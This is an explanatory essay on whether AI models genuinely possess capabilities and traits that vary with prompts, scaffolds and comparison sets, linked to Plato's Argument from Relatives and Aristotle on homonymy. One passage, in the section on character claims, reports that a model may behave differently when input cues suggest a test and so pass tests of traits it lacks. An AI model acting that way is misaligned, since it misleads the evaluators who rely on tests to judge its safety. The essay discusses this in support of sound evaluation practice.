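# Whether AI models genuinely possess the capabilities and traits that depend on context

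## What it means for a model's property to depend on context

Many properties are context-relative, meaning that a thing has them under some conditions or comparisons and lacks them under others. A man of 180 centimetres is tall among jockeys and short among basketball players, and a knife that cuts bread easily may be useless on frozen meat. Much of what people want to know about artificial intelligence (AI) models is of this kind. Whether a model can write working software, is stronger than its rivals, or is agreeable often depends on the wording of a request, the rivals included in the test, or the course of a conversation. This raises the question of whether a model genuinely possesses a property that comes and goes while the model stays the same.

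### Models, prompts, scaffolds and evaluations

A learned model is a large mathematical function that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights stay fixed after training, so everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights.

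By itself, a language model only takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Separate software splits the text into tokens beforehand and afterwards uses the scores to pick the next token, usually with some randomness. Repeating this step produces an answer. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this scoring function alone, that is, with its architecture (the plan of layers and connections) and its weights. Everything else that affects an output belongs to the context.

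The most familiar part of the context is the prompt, the text that the model receives. The same problem can be posed with many different prompts. For example, "What is 23 + 34?" is one of countless ways to pose the problem of adding 23 and 34. Another part of the context is the scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, runs tools such as a web search and keeps track of long tasks. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines a current AI agent as a language model plus a harness. Ordinary users rarely use a model without such additions. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that puts a chat window, web access and other components around several models, such as GPT-5.

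An evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring the results. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that the score is an inference, not a direct measurement. Anyone who treats 94% correct as evidence of a capability has already assumed some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented, and both concern a learned model called M.

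In the first, an evaluator gives M 100 two-digit additions twice, wording the prompt differently each time. M answers 94 correctly under prompt A and 41 under prompt B. The standard error of either score is under five points, so luck cannot explain the gap.

In the second, an evaluator ranks five models by their scores on a fixed test, and M comes first. Two more models then take the test and score higher, so M drops to third of seven, although its weights and score have not changed.

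### Three kinds of relativity

In the addition case, the task stays fixed while the model's success varies with the conditions of use, which are the prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings and computing budget. Measured gaps have been as large as the one in that invented example. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects several measurements, including a finding by Sclar and colleagues that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model from Meta, scored about 9% with the worst prompt, 45 points lower than with the best. These figures date from 2024 and newer models may be steadier, but a single model with such a gap is enough to raise the question.

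Traits such as agreeableness and caution are relative to the situation, and varying with the situation is part of having them. A cautious person, for example, behaves differently at a busy road than in a sandwich shop. AI researchers call such tendencies propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has several options, as distinct from what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model tries for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, while a model with the right amount of caution for this offer tries for the $30. A different offer would require a different amount of caution.

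A language model's situation is easy to confuse with its conditions of use, because both usually arrive as text in the prompt. Text is part of the situation if the property is supposed to respond to it, and part of the conditions of use if not. An insult in the prompt should not change the model's answer to 23 + 34. It may well change how agreeable the reply is, but that would not show that the model was never agreeable.

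In the ranking case, the comparison set changes, which is the group of models against which somebody ranks M, while M and its inputs stay the same. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied rankings that websites build from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and found that a model's place can shift when unrelated models join or leave. So on a real leaderboard, newcomers may also reverse the order of the models already there, rather than only ranking above M.

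Some comparisons depend less on context than others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) contrasts two ways of summarizing results over many tasks. The first is the mean win rate, which is roughly the share of its rivals that a model beats, averaged over the tasks, so it depends on which rivals are included. The second is a head-to-head count of whether a model does at least as well as a particular rival on at least half of the tasks, which doesn't change when other models are added or removed.

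### Four things "genuinely possessed" could mean

Someone who asks whether M genuinely possesses a property may want to know only whether it is ever true to say so. That test is easy to pass. "M is good at two-digit addition" is true when said by someone who uses prompt A, and "M is the best model" is true in a conversation about the original five. But "M is bad at two-digit addition" is also true when said by someone who uses prompt B. Since a property and its opposite can both pass, this can hardly be the test a sceptic has in mind, though it does show that such claims are not simply false.

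A stricter standard requires the sentence to be true without any implied qualification, such as "under prompt A" or "among these five". Neither "good at two-digit addition" nor "the best" meets this standard. Platonist philosophers in antiquity held properties to roughly the same standard, arguing that a person who is tall beside one friend and short beside another is never strictly tall. Applying that argument to learned models is new here. "M can add two-digit numbers" is harder to judge, because "can" may mean only that M succeeds under some suitable conditions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions", which makes the qualification part of the word's meaning.

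A third way to ask whether a property depends on context is to ask whether an exact copy of M in another laboratory must share it, whatever the copy's surroundings. The copy need not share M's rank, since it would come first if it competed only against weak models. But given the same sampling settings, it would still score about 94 on addition under prompt A and about 41 under prompt B. M has this pattern even if nobody ever uses either prompt. So although describing the pattern requires mentioning context, the model alone seems to determine whether M has it. A similar idea underlies the distinction in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) between possessing a capability and successfully displaying it.

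All this assumes agreement on what counts as part of the model, which Harding and Sharadin concede is largely a convention. They count whatever stays the same across all evaluations of the model, and they accept that a complex enough scaffold may amount to a new model. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise note that a capacity missing from a bare language model may appear once a harness surrounds it. Counting M and prompt A together as the model would make the score of 94 out of 100 a property that no longer depends on the choice of prompt, but it would not settle whether M itself has the property. The combination is a different object from M, and a person who downloads M's weights does not get prompt A.

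The last thing a questioner may want is a property that helps to explain and predict behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a capability in these terms, as a latent property (one that nobody observes directly) that accounts for success across tasks. A standard formula from psychological testing makes the idea exact:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the chance of success is one half. With a set to 1, a score of 94% puts M's θ about 2.75 above b, and a score of 41% puts it about 0.36 below. No single θ fits both scores unless the formula also accounts for the prompt, for example by raising b by about 3.1 under prompt B. An adjustment like this can always be chosen to fit two scores, so the fit is not evidence that the adjustment is right.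 It would be some evidence for it if the same 3.1 units also predicted how much prompt B hurts M at subtraction.

The rank does better by this standard than one might expect. For a buyer choosing among those seven models, M's third place is a fair guide to which of them will beat it on similar questions, even though it explains none of M's answers. Some properties that depend on M alone are far less useful. The tenth decimal place of one of M's weights, for example, is almost no help in predicting what M will do.

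### What turns on the answer

Safety assessments often rest on negative claims, such as that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon. Suppose that the evaluator in the first case had only prompt B, and that the skill were dangerous instead of addition. "M is unreliable at this" would accurately summarize the test but mislead anyone who took it as a claim about the weights, because the next user may find prompt A. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. One context in which M reliably succeeds is strong evidence against "cannot", but failures under any number of prompts don't rule out success under an untried one. According to the *International AI Safety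 Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

Published research often leaves out the context in which a model was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the specific models tested. Of the abstracts on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer, only 2.2% disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. They describe a hypothetical clinical study in which a small, older model fails at diagnosis with no reasoning mode and no tools. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a clinician reasonably believes it. They argue that a capability claim that omits the test settings is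 really a claim about a configuration. They did not rerun any of the studies, so it is unknown how many conclusions would change under better settings.

Comparisons between models also depend on the prompt. If a second model, N, answers 70 of the 100 additions correctly under either prompt, M beats it by 24 under prompt A and loses by 29 under prompt B. Even when an evaluator gives both models the same prompt, the choice of prompt determines which model wins. This also happens with real models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites an experiment with 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

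Claims about a model's character are probably the hardest to establish. Someone who calls M agreeable after a week of friendly conversations may have learned something about M, or only something about friendly conversations. The problem is worse for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test, and that such cues are unlikely to be present in ordinary use, so a model that is gentle only under test would pass every test of gentleness. There is some evidence that tendencies carry over between settings. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues strengthened or weakened tendencies such as risk aversion in models from six families, and found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But the researchers had induced those tendencies themselves, so the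 result is better evidence about whether a tendency carries over between tasks than about whether it belongs to the weights.

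## The Platonist argument that relative properties are never strictly possessed

The strictest standard M might have to meet is being F without any qualification. This standard comes from Plato (about 428–348 BC) and his school, the Academy. Plato noticed that many ordinary things have a property in one comparison and its opposite in another. Some of his followers argued that such things never strictly have the property, so something that nobody can see or touch must have it instead.

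### Plato's examples

The best-known example comes from Plato's *Phaedo*, where Socrates observes that sticks and stones can appear equal and unequal without changing. "The equal itself" never appears unequal, so he concludes that it is different from every stick and stone.

Readings of Plato's *Phaedo* differ on what the sticks' equality varies with. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, they appear equal "at one time". White (1987), in *Forms and Sensibles*, has them appear equal to one person and not to another, as when two people see them from different angles. Owen (1957), in *A Proof in the ΠΕΡΙ ΙΔΕΩΝ*, prefers a reading on which they are equal to one thing and not to another. White raises two strong objections to Owen's reading. Every stick is equal to some things and unequal to others, so Socrates would hardly say that this happens only sometimes. He would also be implying that the equal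 itself is equal without being equal to anything, which White thinks is too gross a confusion to attribute to Plato. If White is right, the sticks show how observers can be mistaken about equality, and they are poor evidence that Plato was worried about relative properties.

Other passages leave less doubt. Later in the *Phaedo*, Socrates says that Simmias, who is taller than Socrates and shorter than Phaedo, has both tallness and shortness in him. In the *Republic*, Socrates asks whether any of the many big or heavy things is more truly big or heavy than small or light, and Glaucon replies that each always shares in both opposites. The same is true of doubles, since six is double three and half of twelve. Scholars call this pattern the compresence of opposites, and Robinson (2007) discusses it in *Compresence of Opposites in Nehamas, Irwin, and Fine*. He also cites Plato's contrast in the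 *Symposium* with Beauty itself, which is not beautiful in relation to one thing and ugly in relation to another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* gives the example of Elsie, a cow who is large compared with her calf but not compared with Elmer the bull. But she is a cow, and brown, whatever she is compared with. On one interpretation, Plato wanted something that is large in the way Elsie is a cow. Since no visible thing is large in that way, he supposed that there is a Largeness itself. He called such things Forms. They are unchanging and exist outside space and time, and ordinary things get their properties by "partaking" in them.

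### The Argument from Relatives

Plato's pupil Aristotle (384–322 BC) remarks in his *Metaphysics* that some of the more accurate arguments for Forms produce Forms of relatives. Relatives, such as the equal and the double, are what they are in relation to something else. Aristotle does not set these arguments out, but about five centuries later Alexander of Aphrodisias gave one of them in a commentary on the *Metaphysics*. Clarke (2012), in *The Argument from Relatives*, thinks Alexander probably relied on *On Ideas*, a lost work in which Aristotle described and criticized Platonist arguments. Alexander's commentary contains decent evidence for this. In Gail Fine's translation, which Masaryk University's *Third Man Arguments* reproduces, Alexander says that Aristotle used a neighbouring argument in the first book of *On Ideas*, and that Aristotle refuted this one because it set up Forms even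 of relatives.

The argument starts from a distinction between two ways a word can be true of several things. The word applies homonymously if its meaning is not the same in each case. "Sharp" applies homonymously to a knife and a musical note, because a sharp knife cuts well and a sharp note is high in pitch. The word applies non-homonymously if its meaning is the same in each case, as with "human being" applied to Socrates and Plato.

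The Platonists thought that a word applies non-homonymously to a group of things in one of three ways. In the first, everything in the group strictly is what the word means, as Socrates and Plato are strictly human beings. In the second, everything in the group is only an image of such a thing. Clarke's example is Jacques-Louis David's painting *The Death of Socrates*. A visitor who points to a painted figure and says "that is a human being" seems to be right, although the figure is not truly a human being. He would not seem right if he said "horse". In the third, the group contains both an original (or paradigm) and images of it, like Socrates together with his portraits. Aristotle disagreed about pictures and held that a painted eye is an eye only homonymously.

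Now take four lines, again from Clarke. A and B are each 2 cm long, and C and D are each 3 cm long. A is equal to B but unequal to C and D, and C is equal to D but unequal to A and B. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. "Equal" is true of each of the four lines and means the same of each.
2. If a word is true of several things in a single meaning, then either they are all strictly what it means, or they are all images of something that strictly is, or some are strictly so and the rest are images.
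3. Nothing that is equal in one comparison and unequal in another is strictly equal.
4. Each of the four lines is equal in one comparison and unequal in another.
5. So none of the lines is strictly equal (from 3 and 4).
6. So all of the lines are images of something strictly equal (from 1, 2 and 5).
7. If a thing is an image of something strictly equal, then something strictly equal exists.
8. So something strictly equal exists (from 6 and 7).

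The same reasoning excludes every other visible thing, so whatever is strictly equal must be invisible. The Platonists identified it with the Form of Equal. The conclusion allows several such Forms, but Clarke suggests the Platonists may have thought it extravagant to assume more than one when one would do.

### How Owen, Fine and Clarke read the report

Alexander's Greek is less orderly than that list. Just before the step about images, he writes that we apply "the equal itself" homonymously to the things around here. This seems to contradict premise 1 outright, though the argument relies on that premise a few lines later.

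Owen takes the awkward sentence to be about the expression "strictly equal", which nobody can apply to visible things without ambiguity. On his reading, everyone can still apply plain "equal" to them with a single meaning. Clarke doubts that the Greek allows this, because "the equal itself" has the same form as "the beautiful itself", which Plato uses to name a property, and the word for "itself" does not seem to function like the adverb "strictly".

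Fine takes the sentence to be about definitions. On her reading, "the things around here" are observable properties, such as being 2 cm long. Someone who defined the equality of A and B as being 2 cm long would need another definition for C and D if their length were different, and "equal" would have as many meanings as there are lengths. Since it has only one meaning, equality cannot be any observable length. Socrates has a similar worry about heights in H. N. Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedo*. If one man is taller by a head and another is shorter by a head, then a head makes one man taller and the other shorter. Clarke replies that elsewhere in Alexander's discussion, predicating the Form of Human Being of Socrates means saying that he shares in it, not that anyone could define it by means of him. Fine's claim about definitions would also be unnecessary, because the later steps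 follow without it.

Clarke's own reading revives Suzanne Mansion's suggestion that the argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a view by drawing an unacceptable consequence from it. The opponent believes that "equal" means the same of all the lines, but denies that the lines are images of anything. Since the lines are not strictly equal, if they are not images either, no kind of non-homonymous application is left, and the opponent would have to say that "equal" is homonymous. On this reading, the awkward sentence states a consequence of rejecting Platonism that the Platonists themselves never accepted. Clarke admits that Alexander gives no explicit sign that he is describing an opponent's predicament. Still, the reading explains why the report seems to rule out only two of the three options before it concludes that the word is homonymous, since the opponent has already ruled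 out the third.

Whether the argument denies that things truly have relative properties depends on how it is read. Owen and Clarke take it to deny that the lines are strictly equal. Fine takes it to deny that any length is what equality is, so on this reading line A can still be truly equal to line B.

Fine and Terence Irwin read Plato's other arguments for Forms in a similar way. On their reading, standing firm in battle cannot be what courage is, because it is sometimes courageous and sometimes not, although a particular act of standing firm may be entirely courageous. Robinson thinks that "standing firm is both courageous and not courageous" is only a misleading way of saying that some acts of standing firm are courageous and others are not. On his view, defining courage as standing firm fails because the two do not cover the same acts, which is a good reason to reject the definition but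 no special reason to believe in Forms. He accepts that Plato's arguments can be read as Irwin and Fine read them, but sees little in the arguments that requires it.

Alexander Nehamas, another modern interpreter, also holds that visible things really are equal, beautiful or just. The University of Vermont's *Alexander Nehamas on 'The Imperfection of the Sensible World'*, a set of lecture notes on his paper, contrasts this with the common view that visible things only approximate these properties, as a hand-drawn circle approximates a perfect one. Nehamas objects that the common view gives us no reason to call anything equal or straight, because a slightly crooked line is not straight at all. It has its own crooked shape exactly. In his view, the sticks are fully equal but only accidentally so, since they can be equal in one context and unequal in another without changing in themselves. A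 finger, by contrast, is a finger in every context as long as it does not change. If Nehamas is right about Plato, the sticks are equal, and "not strictly equal" means that they are equal only accidentally.

### Are there only three possibilities?

Everything after premise 5 depends on the threefold division in premise 2. If "equal" can be true of the lines in a single meaning in some other way, the lines need not be images. Alexander gives no argument that the division is complete. Clarke guesses that the Platonists began with "human being", noticed that it applies only to real people and to images of them, and assumed that every other word works the same way. He does not defend this reasoning, and points out that the visitor to the museum may have said something literally false that merely conveyed something true.

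Even if the visitor is right, the step from "human being" to "equal" is weak. People recognize a painted figure as an image because they know what it is an image of, and because it lacks much of what a human being has, such as breath and blood. Neither is true of line A, which lacks nothing it needs to be as long as line B. Perhaps A is simply equal to B, without being strictly equal in the Platonist's sense or an image of something that is.

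Scaltsas (2013), in *Relations as Plural-Predications in Plato*, finds another possibility in Plato's own *Hippias Major*, where Socrates points out that he and Hippias are two, although neither of them is two. Scaltsas argues that Plato understood relations in the same way, so that related things jointly possess a property which neither need possess alone. On this view A and B are equal together, and it is a mistake to ask whether A by itself is strictly equal. The apparent clash of opposites also disappears, because the pair A and B is equal, the pair A and C is unequal, and no pair is both. Scaltsas says that earlier interpreters had missed this account, so the Platonists behind Alexander's report may never have considered it. But it gives them a reason to reject either premise 1, which says that each line is equal, or the completeness of their own division.

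### Why should a change of comparison matter?

According to Premise 3, a thing that is equal in one comparison and unequal in another is not strictly equal. One possible reason is that being both equal and unequal would be a contradiction. Bertrand Russell, whom Duncombe quotes in *Relative Concepts*, accused Plato of mistakenly thinking that if A is greater than B and less than C, then A is both great and small, and that this is a contradiction. Russell called such troubles "infantile diseases of philosophy". Duncombe replies that Plato did understand relative terms, though not quite as modern logicians do.

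One of Plato's own principles also counts against Russell's diagnosis. In the fourth book of the *Republic*, Socrates says that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing and at the same time. *Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument* calls this the principle of opposites. Line A does not violate it by being equal to B and unequal to C, because B and C are different things. Premise 3 therefore needs other support.

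Owen finds an explanation for why the lines are not strictly equal in Alexander's statement that the quantity in visible things "changes and alters continually". He takes this to mean that physical objects are always growing or shrinking by tiny amounts, so A and B are never exactly equal for long. But this explanation has nothing to do with relativity, and it would also apply to properties that involve no comparison, such as being perfectly round. Clarke, following Fine, thinks the "change" is from one comparison to another. The 2 cm in line A "goes" from equal to unequal as attention moves from B to C. This reading fits the *Republic* better, but it doesn't explain why such a shift should count against A's being strictly equal.

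Whether the premises are true depends on what "strictly" means. In the ordinary sense, a thing is strictly equal if it really is equal and not a mere likeness of something equal. Premise 3 is then false, because A really is as long as B and stays so when somebody draws C. In a more demanding sense, a thing is strictly equal only if no comparison makes it unequal. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 2 becomes hard to believe, because being unequal to some things is no evidence that A is an image of anything. The argument appears to use the demanding sense to show that the lines are not strictly equal, and then the ordinary sense to infer that they must be images.

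A Platonist could defend the demanding sense as a condition on learning. If every visible sample of equality is also a sample of inequality, it is unclear how anyone could learn from samples what equality is. Robinson reports Irwin's answer, which seems right. A sample that is both F and not F can still teach us what F is if we can distinguish the ways it is F from the ways it is not. A child who sees A next to B and then next to C is well placed to learn what "equal" means.

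### Does an image prove that its original exists?

Premise 7 says that an image of something strictly equal guarantees that something strictly equal exists. Clarke calls doubt about this premise a serious worry for the last stage of the argument. Painters have produced many images of unicorns, and if those images can exist without unicorns, then an image of something strictly equal can exist without anything strictly equal.

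Some images require an original, as a reflection requires something in front of the mirror and a footprint requires a foot. This is closer to what Plato needed, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the physical world in his theory as a copy that depends on the Forms, which do not depend on it. But it is harder to show that the lines are images in this stronger sense. The Platonists' own illustration was a painting, which can exist even if its subject does not. An opponent can therefore grant that the lines are like paintings without granting that they require an original, though Clarke says that even this would be a large concession.

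### Aristotle's objections

Frede explains in *The doctrine of the Forms under critique* that Aristotle thought several other arguments for Forms proved only that similar things have something in common, and common features do not amount to Forms. He needed other objections to the Argument from Relatives, because it concludes that there is a perfect model of equality and not merely something that equal things share.

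One objection is that relatives do not form a kind "by itself". Forms are meant to exist independently, as a man or a horse does. Nothing is equal in that way, since to be equal is to be equal to something. In Frede's account of Alexander's summary, a relative is like an offshoot of being. A Form of Equal would therefore have to be both independent and, by its nature, dependent on something else. Aristotle presents this as something "we" Platonists say. Frede points out that any Platonists who agreed with him were openly disagreeing with Plato, who uses equality as a leading example of a Form. So the objection is strong against members of the Academy who had already given up Forms of relatives, but Plato could have answered that he never accepted that restriction on Forms.

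The other objection is that whatever is equal must be equal to something. If the Form of Equal is itself equal, there must be a second Equal for it to be equal to, but there is only one Form of each kind. The Form cannot be equal to everything either. If it had the same length as both A and C, then A and C would have the same length, and 2 would be the same as 3. It also cannot be equal only to ordinary lines of one length, because it would then be unequal to the rest and fail the same test that the lines failed.

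P. T. Geach suggested that Plato thought of the Form as a pair of equal things, which would supply the second Equal. Owen rejects this, partly because it would make Aristotle's objection absurd. He adds that the Greek word for "equal" could also mean "of middle size", which does not openly involve a relation. This may make it less strange that anybody called a thing simply equal, although a middle size must surely be the middle of some range.

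A better defence is to deny that the Form is an equal thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several interpretations of sentences such as "Beauty is beautiful". On one, Beauty is a beautiful thing, as Helen of Troy is. On others, the sentence only links Beauty to its own nature. Read in this way, "the Equal is equal" states what equality is and does not describe something with a length, so the Form needs nothing else to be equal to. But this defence undermines the Argument from Relatives. The argument requires a word to mean the same of a paradigm as of its images, and Alexander mentions this as a condition of the inference that the lines are images. If "equal" describes the lines but only states the nature of the Form, it does not mean the same of both.

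### The argument applied to "M is strong"

M fell from first of five to third of seven when two more models were added, and it would come last in a group with only those two. If a model counts as strong when it ranks near the top of its group and weak when it ranks near the bottom, then M is strong in one group and weak in another, much as line A is equal to B and unequal to C.

A model that beats every existing rival is not weak in any group of existing models, so the premise that every model shows both opposites has to allow for possible rivals too. Plato made a similar move in the *Hippias Major*, where, as Robinson recalls, Socrates rejects "a beautiful girl" as an account of beauty because even she is ugly in comparison with the gods. Once possible rivals count, any given model would be weak in some group, unless no better model is possible. So M is not strictly strong in the demanding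 sense. This conclusion is true but not very informative, because it amounts to little more than the point that a ranking needs a group.

The premises about images apply poorly to AI models. M does not resemble a picture of some stronger model. Developers do sometimes train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, which makes the small model a fairly literal copy. But if the copy outscores its rivals, it is as strong as any other model with those scores. A model that imitates correct answers well enough gives correct answers, unlike a painted man, who cannot walk. Even if M were an image of a perfectly strong model, this would not show that such a model exists. Aristotle's objection would also apply again, since a Strong itself would have to be stronger than something.

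Other parts of the debate fit rankings better. M's third place seems to belong to all seven models together, as equality belongs jointly to A and B on Scaltsas's account. It is also accidental in Nehamas's sense, since M really is third but lost first place without changing in itself.

### The argument applied to "M can add"

M scored 94 out of 100 on addition under prompt A and 41 under prompt B. The Platonist argument requires M to have both the ability to add and its opposite. But if "M can add" means that M succeeds under some suitable conditions, its opposite is that M succeeds under no suitable conditions. If prompt A is suitable, M's success there rules out the opposite, regardless of its score under prompt B. Premise 4 therefore fails for "can add", and the Platonist has no compresence of opposites to explain.

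"M adds reliably" is more like "the line is equal", since it is true with prompt A and false with prompt B. If strict reliability means success under every prompt, then M is not strictly reliable. That can be useful to know, especially if the model's users will word their requests in many ways. But no person adds reliably by that standard either, because everyone fails when half asleep or when the question is in a language they cannot read. So people cannot have that standard in mind when they ask whether a model really adds reliably, as a competent adult does.

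Fine and Clarke prefer the explanation that visible things fall short because they vary from one relation to another, and only this explanation applies to a fixed model. Owen's explanation is that visible things are always changing slightly, but M's weights are the same under both prompts.

The mathematical function of addition is a plausible candidate for the paradigm. It assigns the right sum to every pair of numbers however anyone words the question, and M under prompt A comes close to matching it. But addition does not add anything. It is the standard for what an adder should get right, so "can add" is not true of it in the sense that it is true of M. Nehamas's objection to approximation also applies. When M answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the answer is completely correct, and the 59 wrong answers under prompt B make M less reliable without making that answer less correct.

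Fine's version of the argument applies best to AI models, because it concerns what a property is rather than whether a particular thing has it. Scoring above 90 under prompt A is not what it is to be able to add, just as being 2 cm long is not what it is to be equal. A model that had only memorized the answers to those 100 questions would get the score without being able to add, and a model that adds well only under prompt B could add but wouldn't get the score. We can see this without positing a Form of Adding, because it is enough that one can occur without the other, as with standing firm and courage in Robinson's reply to Fine.

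## The homonymy reply: the word changes its meaning with the context

In Jonathan Swift's novel *Gulliver's Travels*, Gulliver is large among the tiny people of Lilliput and small among the giants of Brobdingnag. A Platonist would conclude that he is never strictly large. In a note to his study of the Argument from Relatives, Clarke describes the reply that perhaps only the meaning of "large" changes as Gulliver travels. The word might mean "more than six inches tall" in Lilliput and "more than eighty feet tall" in Brobdingnag. If Gulliver is six feet tall, he strictly has the first property and strictly lacks the second wherever he goes.

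The same reply can be made about M, the invented model that got 94 of 100 additions right under prompt A and 41 under prompt B. If "can add" means one thing to people who use prompt A and another to people who use prompt B, M may, strictly speaking, have the first ability and lack the second.

### Which premise the reply denies

The Platonist argument starts from the premise that a word such as "equal" or "large" has the same meaning for everything in the group. The homonymy reply is that the meaning changes with the context. Gulliver in Lilliput and a ninety-foot giant in Brobdingnag can then each strictly be what "large" means in that place, without both resembling some perfectly large thing. This holds even if the Platonist keeps the premise that nothing with opposite properties strictly has either. Once the context fixes the meaning of "large", Gulliver is not both large and not large,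 so the premise does not apply to him.

In Clarke's reconstruction, the Platonist expects opponents to find the homonymy reply unattractive. The Platonist would insist that a single definition of "large" covers both a mountain that is large in height and a marketplace that is large in area. Clarke cites David Sedley's observation that in Plato's *Hippias Major*, Hippias is supposed to agree without argument that one thing, "the exceeding", makes all large things large. The reply is even harder to believe about "equal", because the word would need a new meaning for every length. Someone who measures two pairs of lines, one pair longer than the other, and calls both pairs equal does not seem to have changed the word's meaning.

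Homonymy also threatens the argument's threefold division of the ways a word can have one meaning. Suppose that "human being" means a two-footed land animal when said of Socrates, and an image of a two-footed land animal when said of his portraits. Clarke argues that Socrates and his portraits then no longer share a meaning, so the mixed group of originals and images drops out. The portraits do share a meaning with each other, but each strictly is an image of a two-footed land animal, so they belong with the things that strictly are what the word means. Only that first kind is left, and the Platonist can no longer say that the lines are equal only as images. Either the lines are strictly equal or "equal" has several meanings, and neither answer leads to a Form.

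### Aristotle's definition

Aristotle, in *The Categories*, calls things homonymous when they share a name but the definition that goes with the name differs for each. His example is a man and a figure in a picture, which are both called "animal". A man and an ox are synonymous, because both are animals by the same definition. Aristotle's use of these terms differs from that of English grammar because, as Ward explains in *Aristotle on Homonymy*, he applies them primarily to things and only secondarily to words.

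If homonymy concerns things, a dictionary cannot settle whether M adds in the same sense under both prompts. That depends on whether what M does under each prompt fits the same definition, which someone would have to investigate.

Aristotle's example of the eye shows how demanding a definition can be. In a passage from *On the Soul* that Clarke quotes, he says that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye only homonymously, like a stone or painted eye. A blind eye may look just like a working eye and consist of the same tissue, but it lacks the ability to see, which the definition requires.

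### Tests for homonymy

Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook for debaters, lists many ways to detect homonymy. One is to look at opposites. The opposite of a sharp note is a flat one and the opposite of a sharp edge is a dull one, so "sharp" has more than one meaning. Another is to check whether the word names things of unrelated kinds, as the Greek for "donkey" named both an animal and an engine. A debater can also define the word in two combinations and then remove what is specific to each. The Greek word for "white" also meant "clear", so a "white" body is a body of a certain colour and a "white" note is a note that is easy to hear. Removing "body" and "note" leaves "of a certain colour" and "easy to hear", which are different meanings. Finally, a debater can ask whether the things are comparable. A sharp flavour and a sharp note are not equally sharp, and neither is sharper than the other.

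These tests indicate fairly clearly that "can add" has the same meaning under both prompts. Removing the prompt from "able to add under prompt A" and "able to add under prompt B" leaves the same thing, "able to give the sum of two numbers". M's scores under the two prompts can also be compared, since 94 is better than 41.

The test of opposites does reveal an ambiguity here, but it is the same under both prompts. Aristotle points out that "to fail to see" may mean to lack the power of sight or to have it and not use it, so "to see" must also have two meanings. "M fails to add" is ambiguous in the same way. Two people can agree that M gave 59 wrong answers under prompt B and disagree about whether M lacked the ability or merely did not use it. They can disagree in the same way about the six wrong answers M gave under prompt A.

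For "strong", the outcome depends on who writes the definitions. M came first in a group of five models and third in a group of seven. If "strong" means "near the top of its group" both times, it has one meaning. Someone who favours the homonymy reply might instead define it as "scores above 80" in the first group and "scores above 90" in the second, much as Clarke's note does with inches and feet. The remainders then differ, so the word counts as homonymous. The test therefore can't show which account is right, because it needs a definition to start from. Aristotle warns that ambiguity can creep into the definitions themselves, and a defender of the reply could say that "its group" is ambiguous.

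This difficulty is more serious when the word is "reasons", said of both a person and a model. If to reason is to move from premises to conclusions that follow from them, the definition fits any person or model that does so. If it is to go through a conscious train of thought, the definition may fit only the person, and a model's reasoning would be reasoning in name only, as a painted eye is an eye in name only. Most of the disagreement is about which definition is right, and no test for homonymy can settle that. Comparing a person's and a model's scores on a logic test does not settle it either, because a sceptic can say that the scores compare their answers and not their reasoning, just as a painted eye may be wider than a real one without being more of an eye.

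The test of opposites does separate two uses of "reasoning" within AI. In "reasoning model", the word refers to a way of producing answers, and the opposite is a model that answers without working through intermediate steps. When a model is said to reason well, the word refers to the quality of its answers, and the opposite is a model that reasons badly, which a reasoning model can do.

### Homonymous things are not comparable

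In *Physics*, Aristotle explains that a pen, a wine and the highest note in a scale cannot be compared in sharpness because "sharp" applies to them only homonymously. The highest note can be compared with the leading-note because "sharp" means the same thing for both.

A cook can rank two knives by how easily they cut, and a musician can rank two notes by pitch, but there is no answer to whether a bread knife is sharper than F sharp. In *Aristotle on Comparison*, Comay del Junco (2022) asks the same question about F sharp and three-year-old cheddar, and adds that the two may still be comparable in some other respect. For example, a musician who cannot digest lactose may find the note more pleasurable than the cheese. Homonymy therefore rules out only comparisons made in terms of the homonymous word.

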